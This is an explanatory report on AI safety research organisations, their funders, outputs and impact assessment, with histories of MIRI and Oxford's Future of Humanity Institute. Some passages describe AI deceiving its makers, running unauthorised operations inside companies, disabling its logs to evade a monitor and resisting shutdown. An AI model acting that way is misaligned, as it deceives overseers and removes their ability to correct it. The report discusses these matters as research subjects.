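# AI safety research organisations: their history, their output and how their impact is judged

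## What AI safety research organisations are and what they produce

AI safety research organisations are bodies, or distinct teams inside larger bodies, whose stated purpose is research to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The first, the Singularity Institute, opened in 2000 and was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The field stayed tiny for more than a decade. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford did almost all the work in 2014, spending $1.75 million between them. There are now a few hundred such organisations, and their largest private funder expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Donors, governments and job seekers have reason to ask which of these organisations reduce the danger, but there is no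 agreed way to determine this.

The danger that most concerns these organisations is loss of control. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI systems, argues roughly as follows. AI systems will probably come to do most of what people can do, from running businesses to inventing technologies. (METR used to list discovering new cybersecurity flaws among these future abilities, but removed it because current systems can do it.) Superficial attempts to give a system good aims may produce one that flatters or deceives its makers. If such systems become broadly more capable than people and pursue goals that conflict with ours, people could lose the power to correct them without anyone intending it. This might happen too quickly for people to respond once the danger is obvious.

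Expert views on how likely this is vary widely, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Governments commissioned the report as a survey of the evidence, and more than 100 experts contributed. In early 2026 METR studied the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation inside those companies, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation, according to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

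### Five kinds of organisation

An independent nonprofit depends on grants and donations. Its own staff write its research agenda, meaning the set of problems it works on and its reasons for choosing them, but they can only pursue an agenda that somebody will pay for. It can publish what it likes unless it has promised secrecy in return for access to a company's models. Nonprofits differ in whose money they accept. METR refuses payment from AI companies and donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses their models free of charge and has a small contract with the European AI Office. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, accepts contracts from large AI companies, including Google, as its *Support us* page acknowledges. Refusing company money makes hiring harder, because METR has to compete with the same companies for staff, as its founder, Barnes, points out in *ElizabethBarnes's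 quick takes*. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that a nonprofit that takes company money through an intermediary foundation is still dependent, "at one remove".

Grants from governments and foundations pay for much of the research at university centres. Professors choose their own problems within the scope of funders' calls, and they publish openly because their careers depend on it. The best-known example is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Smaller teams work the same way. Three researchers at Ohio State, for example, hold a $500,000 safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a private foundation, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*. One of the experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) suspected some prejudice in the AI safety community against traditional academic research.

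A company safety team works inside a firm that builds AI, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The firm funds the team, sets its priorities and decides what it may publish, but also gives researchers access to unreleased models and data on how millions of people use the released ones. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that companies favour research on alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend) and testing before release, and give less attention to problems that appear after release, such as bias. Several of the experts in *Studying People to Study AI* also doubted the rigour and neutrality of company research.

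Taxpayers fund a government institute, and ministers or officials set its remit, which can change with politics. In 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two of several renamings that *A genealogy of AI safety* records. An institute's agenda can still be broad. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which Singapore's institute carries on its website, covers topics from testing whole systems to assessing loss-of-control risk. Secrecy and law restrict what government researchers can do and say. *Bridging Boundaries* (2025) describes such political and legal constraints in the neighbouring field of online trust and safety, and *Signals in the Noise* adds that national interest is in tension with monitoring a country's own AI companies.

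Investors fund safety startups and expect a return, so the founders choose problems that might become products and publish when it suits the business. Examples include Goodfire, which sells tools for examining the inner workings of models, and Gray Swan, which works in AI security. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts about $268 million of venture money in such firms. That total cannot include Safe Superintelligence, which raised about $3 billion in two years, so the size of this group depends heavily on which firms are counted. Safe Superintelligence is also the extreme case of a startup that publishes little. *AI safety ecosystem research notes*, which tried to map the whole field in spring 2026, put the company's staff at about 50 and found that its entire public output was a 217-word statement and a link for job applicants.

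Organisations sometimes change from one kind to another. Ought, a nonprofit that did alignment research, sold its intellectual property to a new company, Elicit, in September 2023, and most of its staff moved to the company.

### The main private funders

A few donors decide which AI safety research organisations outside companies and governments grow. Most of the funding figures here come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which mixes published totals with estimates.

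- Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz; Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building as $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025.
- The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and holds shares in it worth about $130 billion, by the figure that the Future of Life Institute (2026) reproduces; Manifund expects it to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, but by November it had not published a list of those grants.
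- Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and directed about $60 million to the field in 2025.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz, and its annual total rose from $35 million to $64 million.
- Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit with interests in AI misuse and the welfare of AI systems, plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, some of it to causes other than AI.
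- The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors, takes none from major AI companies or their employees, and aims to raise about $100 million in 2026.
- Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, gave $10 million in 2025, chiefly to academics.
- The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, often to individuals, from 2017 until it closed in August 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund has taken its place.

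Much of this wealth rises and falls with the AI industry. Manifund's founder, Chen (2026), suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to it. Stan (2026) calls independent scrutiny "a derivative of frontier AI valuations" in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. To limit the conflict of interest, when Coefficient Giving invests in a for-profit AI company, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default. This keeps its policy grants separate from any stake in those firms, but it doesn't protect grantees if a crash halves their donors' wealth.

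### Kinds of output

Output is whatever an organisation produces, and papers are only part of it.

- Other specialists check a peer-reviewed paper before a journal or conference accepts it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems on people's choices between pairs of behaviours, appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
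- Authors post a preprint online without waiting for reviewers. *Math for AI safety* (2026) is a recent one, an invitation to mathematicians with a set of open problems.
- A forum post has no reviewers except the readers who comment under it. *A genealogy of AI safety*, with its table of 323 dated events, went up on LessWrong, the forum where much of the field talks to itself.
- Software and datasets are tools for other researchers. METR has released Hawk, a platform for running large numbers of tests on AI models.
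- An evaluation report sets out what outsiders learned about a particular model or company. In September 2026 METR (2026) published one on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, after testing the model over ten business days. Anthropic paid nothing, and had the chance to review and edit the text before METR signed it off.
- Trained researchers are the product of programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with mentors for a first project.
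- Policy advice goes to governments. In March 2025 METR sent the White House science office its suggested priorities for the American AI Action Plan.
- Work kept private includes the unpublished part of a study that METR carried out at Anthropic in October 2026.

Published evaluations can leave out much of the evidence behind them. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to internal data and documents to judge how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When a committee of the British parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply the missing material because it could help other AI developers, and accepted that this "makes it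 hard for others to verify METR's work". Evaluators also choose to keep some information secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing.

### From output to impact

Uptake is the use of an output by someone outside the organisation, such as an AI company, a regulator or another researcher. Impact is the difference the output makes to the risk it was meant to reduce. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the organisation or the grant, and any claim about impact compares it with what did happen.

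A nonprofit might have four researchers spend a year and $1 million on a paper describing a monitor, a program that watches an AI agent and alerts staff if the agent tries to switch off its own logs. The output is easy to establish because anyone can download the paper, and the nonprofit's accounts show what it cost.

Uptake is harder to trace. The paper receives 80 citations, many from students who will never run a monitor. One AI company mentions it in a public safety document. Another builds the monitor into its internal systems, which may be the most important use, but a count of visible uses will miss it because the company does not discuss its security.

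Then the monitor raises 30 alarms in its first year at the second company. This is decent evidence that it catches misbehaviour in today's models. It is much weaker evidence that it would catch the kind of system the researchers had in mind, a far more capable one that has worked out what the monitor looks for. The alarms might even do harm if they make managers feel safe enough to release the next model sooner. From here on, somebody has to estimate the monitor's effect on the risk of catastrophe. Suppose it lowers that risk by one in 100,000 for every month it runs. Over five years, the reduction is about 60 in 100,000.

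But if the company's own engineers would have built the same thing six months later, the paper deserves credit only for those six months, or 6 in 100,000, a tenth of the first figure. No one can look up what would have happened without the paper. One could ask the engineers, but they may not know or may not be free to answer. A donor would also want to know how the four researchers' time and the $1 million would otherwise have been used.

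Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method in the 2017 paper on human preferences, became standard practice, but the paper's impact is uncertain. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds 25 preprints on the method in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. The method made models better at following instructions. This also made them easier to sell, which plausibly sped up the development that worries safety researchers, and we can't tell from preprint counts which effect was larger.

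### Why judging them is hard

The impact of AI safety organisations is hard to measure because they are trying to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened. A charity that hands out mosquito nets can compare deaths in villages with and without them, but a year without an AI catastrophe is to be expected whether the safety work was excellent or useless. Feedback on the research is also slow, since a theorem or technique may matter only for systems that nobody has built yet, and funders have to decide on next year's grants long before then.

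*'GiveWell for AI Safety'* tried to do for the field what GiveWell, a charity evaluator, does for global health. There were more than 50 organisations, too many to assess in the 20 or so hours available. Narrowing the search to nonprofits trying to make superintelligent systems (ones far more capable than people) safe left 13, six of which were publicly asking for donations. The writer did not know how to rank those six. Their work was harder for an outsider to understand than testing or policy work, and the large funders, who had presumably looked into some of them, published little of their reasoning.

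Safety organisations' outputs are hard to compare even when they are visible. Between March and June 2026 METR produced a risk report covering four companies, an evaluation of an unreleased model, the Hawk software, several research notes and a survey, and there is no obvious way to weigh one against another. Later attempts to count the field's papers and organisations, or to model cost-effectiveness, each have to choose a weighting. Using money as a common unit is misleading. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* gives the example of a researcher who leaves a thinly funded nonprofit for OpenAI. The field's measured spending on that person rises about tenfold, whether or not the work changes.

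That leaves expert judgement, but experts are scarce. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists hoping to spend tens of billions of dollars and only a tiny number of advisers able to vet the opportunities. It is a recruitment notice for Coefficient Giving, which has a reason to stress the shortage, but the difficulty is real. People who can judge the quality of a technical paper tend to work in the field, where they are one another's colleagues, grantees and rivals. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. It has named four of them, including FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that lists the fund among its principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

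Safety research organisations with close ties to an AI developer can still criticise its work. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR relied partly on material that Anthropic had shared in confidence, so readers cannot see all the evidence behind its finding.

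## The Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2012, and the first outside critique

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 20, and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the field's first organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, on 27 July 2000. Its original goal was nearly the opposite of its later work. According to the institute, which has called itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013, the founders wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality, so a machine much cleverer than people would also be more moral, and there would be nothing to gain by waiting.

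Accounts differ on when this changed. MIRI dates both Yudkowsky's change of mind and the institute's turn to alignment to 2000–2003. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the same years for the change of mind, but also reports that the institute's tax forms for 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI with goals that are good for people. Less than a year after the institute's founding, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) already described how to design a benevolent AI. Yudkowsky later wrote on his personal website that everything he had produced up to 2002 was "completely obsolete". The dates are consistent if the change was gradual. Benevolence was probably one design feature among several in 2001, and had become the main problem by about 2003.

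The institute still planned to build an AI. In 2007 it hired Ben Goertzel as director of research, and the next year it backed OpenCog, his project on the architecture of general AI. As late as 2011 its staff talked about assembling a team to build a Friendly AI, which might cost several million dollars a year.

### Essays, conferences and a few papers

The institute's first big technical project was Flare, a programming language for AI development. The institute started work on it in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003 because Yudkowsky had decided that it was the wrong problem to work on.

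His essays did much better. He founded the LessWrong forum in February 2009, and by April he had finished the Sequences, a long series of blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI. Many of the people who joined the institute's visiting fellows programme had first heard of the institute on LessWrong. In 2010 he began to publish a Harry Potter fan fiction about rational thinking. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, at least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 had first come across the institute through that story.

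The Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI and other future technologies, began as a one-day event at Stanford in May 2006. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) puts attendance at about 1,000. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's study of the institute's tax filings, reports that the 2007 Summit cost $101,577 and that the event was making a small surplus by 2010. The writer thought the Summit a particular success but acknowledged that most of a conference's benefits come later and are hard to evaluate. Singularity University bought the Summit in December 2012.

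The institute produced few technical papers. *SIAI—An Examination* reproduces its list for 2009, which has five papers and five talks. Four of the talks were at the institute's own Summit. Four of the papers went to two conferences on computing and philosophy, and the fifth, by the visiting fellow Peter de Blanc, was the only mathematics paper.

All this came from a very small organisation. It ended 2004 with about $32,000 in the bank. Three donors gave it $323,000 in 2007, including $125,000 from the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, interviewed the staff about their work and finances. His notes (Karnofsky 2011) list four full-time employees, on salaries from $36,000 to $80,000, and several researchers who received room, board and in some cases $1,500 a month. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had received between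 $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel.

### GiveWell's doubts

Karnofsky had taken the danger seriously from the start. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he called it a shame that many people laughed off discussion of AI risk, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. When he asked the staff in 2011 what they would do with much more money, they had no immediate plans for it. He also told them that he saw few achievements that many people attempt and few manage, such as patents, commercial products or publications outside philosophy. They replied that they were trying to publish more in academic journals but were wary of patents and products, because knowledge useful for building AI might help somebody build an unfriendly one first. Karnofsky suggested speech recognition and translation as harmless areas, but the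 staff disagreed.

On 11 May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique on LessWrong, explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. Luke Muehlhauser, who had arrived as an intern in April 2011 and become executive director that November, read a draft. He accepted that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but not clearly answered in anything the institute had written. He and Yudkowsky then published separate replies.

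### The danger of a "Friendly" maximiser

Karnofsky's first objection was that the institute's own plan was dangerous. A Friendly AI would have a utility function, a rule that scores every possible state of the world, and would act to make the score as high as possible. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster on switching on such an AI at more than 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the institute's formal argument that the function was safe. The mathematics might not capture the values the programmers intended, or those values might themselves be disastrous. Even if the values were fine, the AI's picture of the world could be wrong in a way that showed up only after it had changed a great deal. The institute held that a small error in any of these would be fatal. Karnofsky's underlying worry was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody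 can test them in stages.

Muehlhauser agreed that the problem was this hard and added other difficulties. An AI's values might shift as it revised its basic concepts, or the idea of a Friendly AI might be incoherent. But he argued that if nobody tried to build a Friendly AI, somebody would almost certainly build an unfriendly one. He therefore thought the first objection was persuasive only if Karnofsky could name a safer alternative, which was the subject of the second objection.

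Karnofsky did not accept this, and he seems to have been right. Even if his alternative failed, the institute's plan could still be worse than a third approach, perhaps one that nobody could think of until AI was more advanced.

### Tool AI

The alternative was what Karnofsky called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. He argued that a far more intelligent system could work the same way. Both a tool and an agent begin by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given the data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool describes it to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the execution. The tool's instructions would give it no reason to deceive anyone, and people could use it to study how to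 make an agent safe, which might make any earlier theory of Friendliness obsolete. Karnofsky was bothered that the institute had published almost nothing about this possibility.

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky examined the program that Karnofsky had sketched in Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011), an exchange with the donor Jaan Tallinn. The program works out what the user wants, predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome and reports the action with the highest score. No computer can check every possible action, and even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A real planner therefore needs a search method, and the plans it finds will depend on that method as well as on what the user wants.

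A very good planner would also need to invent methods. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They succeeded by doing original research and writing new code. A tool that outdid them would have to be able to do the same, so it would be much more complex than a route finder.

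People may be unable to check what a tool reports, such as a claim that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. If the program must produce plans that people can understand, it has to choose what to tell them partly by how they will react. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the system replies that death is near and unavoidable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true. Scoring the system on good outcomes rather than accurate predictions would rule this out, but it would also reward lies that lead to good outcomes.

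He concluded that a tool needs much the same safety specialists as an agent. He also thought it unfair to blame the institute for neglecting the idea, since AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not thought of it as the obvious solution either. He pointed out that most software acts without asking, as when a car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's permission.

Muehlhauser added that teams have an incentive to build agents because agents are powerful, so even if the first six teams to reach advanced AI build only tools, the seventh may build an agent. This argument has held up well. Companies first sold large language models mainly as systems that answer questions, then turned them into agents because customers wanted the work done for them. Karnofsky was partly right too, since systems that mostly gave answers came first and researchers learned from them. He had also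 considered the risk of reckless programmers, but thought the remedy was security measures to stop them, because people who ignored ordinary caution were unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness.

### Too many assumptions at once

The third objection was that the institute's work would matter only if many separate things turned out to be true. Five independent assumptions that are each 70% likely, for example, have only about a 17% chance of all being true.

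Karnofsky doubted in particular that AI would jump suddenly from narrow skills to general superiority. Specialised programs were overtaking people in one field after another, and by the time a general system arrived, these programs might have changed the world so much that theories from 2012 were useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He also thought safety might come as part of making AI work at all. As far as he knew, the programmers of IBM's quiz-playing system Watson could judge its intelligence only by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. He thought it over 90% likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

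Muehlhauser replied that the case needed much less than this. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks but won't necessarily do what people like, and that research can improve the odds and should start now. This argument didn't require a sudden jump. The institute wasn't committed to one design and wanted experts who could change direction as AI developed.

The argument still depends on all four claims, but each is easier to believe than the story Karnofsky criticised. The last claim is the weakest, because necessary research can still come too early to be useful. Muehlhauser argued for starting early because the mathematics might take decades, companies had little incentive to do it, and AI might be closer than it looked. The change could also be abrupt without any machine improving itself. If computers were already plentiful when someone wrote the right program, one AI could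 become 10 billion as fast as people could copy it.

Karnofsky's rejoinder matters for judging any research organisation. Outsiders can check whether an organisation with a narrow task delivers the particular results it promises. They have much less to check when an organisation will do whatever reduces the risk, so donors have to rely on the quality of its people. Muehlhauser's defence of the institute as a broad effort had made its arguments stronger and its record more important.

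### Signs of weak organisation

Karnofsky thought this record was poor. The institute had published an enormous amount of argument without clearly answering his basic objections. It had few impressive endorsements, and its best-known supporters, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, did not seem to share its views on Friendliness. Its staff considered themselves unusually rational, but he saw no commercial success, major prize or clear innovation to support that belief. They also spent most of their time on things other than AI or safety theory. In 2011, for example, the institute's president, Michael Vassar, was planning expert panels on confusing subjects such as nutrition.

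In November 2009 Amy Willey, an intern, discovered that someone had stolen $118,803 from the Singularity Institute, nearly a fifth of its receipts that year. Karnofsky complained that the institute had never given a satisfactory public explanation of the theft.

Muehlhauser conceded much of this. He agreed that the arguments were often vague, that the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements, and that its leaders had often been irrational about running an organisation. He said two former employees had taken the money, courts had ordered them to repay all of it, and the institute had so far recovered several thousand dollars. He added that at least three staff members now checked the accounts regularly. He recalled that when he became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice before. Yudkowsky said he had known he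 could not run the institute himself, and the people he hoped would do it had not succeeded.

Muehlhauser defended the institute on other points. He argued that a safety team needed a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and that the institute had neither, so it had spent its first decade finding supporters through LessWrong and the Summits. One person the Summit had brought in, he said, was the philosopher David Chalmers, who later wrote papers about the singularity. He thought commercial products would have been a distraction. He also cited psychological research in which rationality only weakly predicts success. Karnofsky thought rationality strongly predicted success among people as privileged as the institute's supporters, and he continued to treat success as the best evidence of it.

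The defence of the first decade is reasonable but limited. The institute attracted donors and recruits, both of which a research team needs. But the defence relied on what the institute might do next, and in 2012 donors had very little technical research by which to judge it.

### Does a tiny chance justify a donation?

Some of the institute's supporters replied that extinction would be so bad that even a minute chance of preventing it was worth paying for. None of the objections above would refute this argument. Karnofsky considered it a case of Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises you an astronomically large reward for the contents of your wallet. Even if you think the stranger is almost certainly lying, a large enough promised reward makes the expected gain greater than what you would hand over.

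He had argued the point in 2010 with the philosopher Nick Beckstead in the comments under GiveWell's post on the Summit. Beckstead compared safety work to voting. In some American states a single vote has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and nobody calls voting there a Pascal's mugging. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million lives on average, counting only people already alive. A 1 in 10 million chance of achieving that would therefore save seven lives on average and lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion. Beckstead thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly do as much.

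Karnofsky was willing to pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had good reason to trust the figure. But he could not comfortably put the institute's chance of success above any threshold, however low, and he suspected that people give vague stories a higher probability than they deserve only because the mind can't handle very small numbers. Beckstead replied that one can be sure a probability exceeds one in a million without knowing what it is. That is true of many probabilities, including the chance that AI is dangerous, but less obviously true of the chance that a donation to one small organisation reduces the danger, particularly if the organisation might increase it.

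The institute didn't use this argument, as its staff told Karnofsky in 2011, and Muehlhauser repeated in 2012 that the probability of a large impact was not tiny. A deeper disagreement remained over what to compare the institute with. Muehlhauser compared it with other groups working on AI risk, of which there were hardly any, while Karnofsky compared it with every charity asking for money. Karnofsky advised donors who cared about extinction to put their donations into a fund and wait for something better. Muehlhauser thought reforming the institute would be easier than replacing it.

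### What Karnofsky changed his mind about

Four years later, Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* why he now supported work on AI risk. He had always wondered why so few people with relevant expertise were worried. He had guessed that AI researchers had good reasons they hadn't bothered to state, and the distinction between tools and agents had seemed like one of them. Then he got to know the researchers, saw how they received Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico. He concluded that he had been deferring to experts who did not exist, because no established field studied the question.

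He had also come to think better of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Some of them had pressed the case for AI risk on him. He had once put little weight on effective altruists' views because they drew strange conclusions from simple logic, but he now thought they had recognised early that AI risk was an important problem.

His third change of mind is the most relevant to judging research organisations. In 2012 he had been pessimistic about any project that could not try something, see the result and adjust. Reading the history of philanthropy persuaded him that people had often done great good mainly by reasoning ahead, even allowing for successes being better remembered than failures. He still preferred projects with feedback where available, and thought effective altruists gave feedback too little weight.

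This removed his main grounds for staying out of the field, though it did not imply that the institute had been well run in 2012 or that a tool AI could not work. His change of mind was a major factor in the decision by the Open Philanthropy Project (later Coefficient Giving) to fund work on AI risk.

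## University centres from 2005 and the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

While the Singularity Institute was looking for supporters outside academia, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom was starting a research group at Oxford. He was a postdoctoral fellow there when he heard that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, planned to pay for research on the future at the university. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, at the time the largest donation in its history, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. A small part of it went to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which lasted 19 years, although this first funding was enough to employ a few people for three.

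Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist who worked at the institute from January 2006 until it closed, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). He calls it an oral history and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete.

### From human enhancement to AI

FHI's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was its share of a European Union study on the ethics of enhancing human abilities such as memory. Bostrom had only three salaried researchers. They did the work the grant required and tried to keep some time for the questions they cared about more: technologies that might change the human condition, catastrophes that might end it, and how to reason about such uncertain things. AI was one topic among several at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky spoke. FHI also helped start the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, and LessWrong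 later grew out of it.

By about 2010 the academic debate on enhancement had settled into fixed positions, and FHI's staff thought AI mattered more. The shift to AI was partly accidental. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential, and the chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired two technical safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

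Funding limited how fast FHI could move. According to Sandberg's breakdown, the Oxford Martin School supplied 60% of its money between 2005 and 2016, private donors gave 20%, and the reinsurance company Amlin gave the other 20%. Amlin wanted to know whether relying on the same few catastrophe models put the whole reinsurance industry in danger. The research was useful, but FHI would probably not have chosen it.

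Open Philanthropy gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about three times what Martin's school, Amlin and private donors had given in the first 11 years. Its staff grew to about 40 shortly before the pandemic. The largest team was the Governance of AI Program, which Allan Dafoe had set up in 2017 to study how governments and companies should handle advanced AI, since a technical solution would be of little use if developers did not adopt it.

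### What the institute produced

According to its final report, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, five books, and 20 reprints and translations from November 2005 to July 2007. Another 32 papers were in preparation. The Singularity Institute, by comparison, listed five papers for the whole of 2009. FHI's report has no publication count for the institute's full 19 years.

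The comparison makes FHI look better than it should, because its early researchers had to publish work that other academics would recognise. Sandberg concedes that they may have done a fair amount of it to satisfy grants. In a comment he reproduces, FHI blamed this scattered output on a lack of unrestricted money and worried that private donors would hold the less relevant papers against it. A publication count from these years therefore shows that FHI could do academic work, but gives little indication of how much of that work concerned catastrophic risk, let alone AI.

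Its best-known output was Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a New York Times bestseller. The book drew on two claims that FHI researchers had already set out in papers. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. The founders of the Singularity Institute had initially assumed the opposite. The second, instrumental convergence, is that systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help achieve nearly any goal.

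FHI's shorter papers also gave the field some of its vocabulary. The "unilateralist's curse", for example, is the higher risk of a mistake when any one of several well-meaning groups can take a step that affects everybody. Suppose ten laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous discovery is safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes it is about 65%. Bostrom and his co-authors recommended that such groups defer to one another's judgement or set up institutions to coordinate.

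Other work was closer to engineering. Armstrong and Laurent Orseau wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), on how to stop a learning system without teaching it to resist being stopped. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that a collection of specialised AI services could provide most of the benefits of superintelligence with little need for a single agent with its own goals. His proposal resembled Karnofsky's "tool AI" but was more developed, and it came from an institute that had done much to popularise worries about agents.

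FHI gave a lot of policy advice. The British parliament invited eight FHI staff to give presentations, and Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in 2015. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, advised the UN Secretary-General's office, and Boris Johnson quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* in a speech to the General Assembly in 2021. FHI staff also helped to write *Future Proof* (2021), a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks. These are examples of uptake in a loose sense. Johnson's quotation is good evidence that someone in his office knew of the book, but not that any policy changed.

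The people who passed through the institute may have been more important. Dafoe's programme became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI in 2021. Jan Leike went on to help develop reinforcement learning from human feedback and to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Katja Grace began the project that became AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future of their field. *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), Ough's longer version of the same history, counts dozens of the institute's former staff working at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies.

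Ough thinks the world would have taken up AI governance without FHI, but later and with fewer trained people. That is plausible, and the time gained could matter a great deal if it was useful. But *Superintelligence* also impressed people who wanted to build the technology. Sam Altman, who later co-founded OpenAI, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk, and Ough acknowledges that a less vivid book might have left such people less alert to what AI could do. Bostrom says it is too early to tell whether FHI was a success.

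Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, was harsher, telling Ough that a good part of the research was of low quality and perhaps even harmful. She mainly objected that FHI treated dangers such as AI and pandemics separately, when it should have studied the institutions and incentives that produce all of them. FHI usually answered that studying institutions and incentives was a valid approach but unlikely to give a small institute quick results. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former supporter of the movement around FHI, attacked its ethics, calling its ideology "eugenics on steroids", as Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* reports.

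### How it closed

FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and by 2011 the two were already at odds over administration. Bostrom protected his researchers from teaching and paperwork, and spent little time on relations with the faculty. For a while this did not seem to threaten FHI, but the institute eventually grew to have more people than the faculty, and most of them were not philosophers. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world.

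The quarrels were often petty. The faculty complained that FHI staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. FHI's administrators had to read and write 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. They made that amount of work a unit and called it the Oxford.

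Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened when the faculty got a new chair in 2018, the same year as the £13.3 million grant. The faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring, and much of the money was still unspent when FHI closed. In 2019 staff listed possible threats to FHI's survival in a shared document, and many of them named some kind of trouble with the administration.

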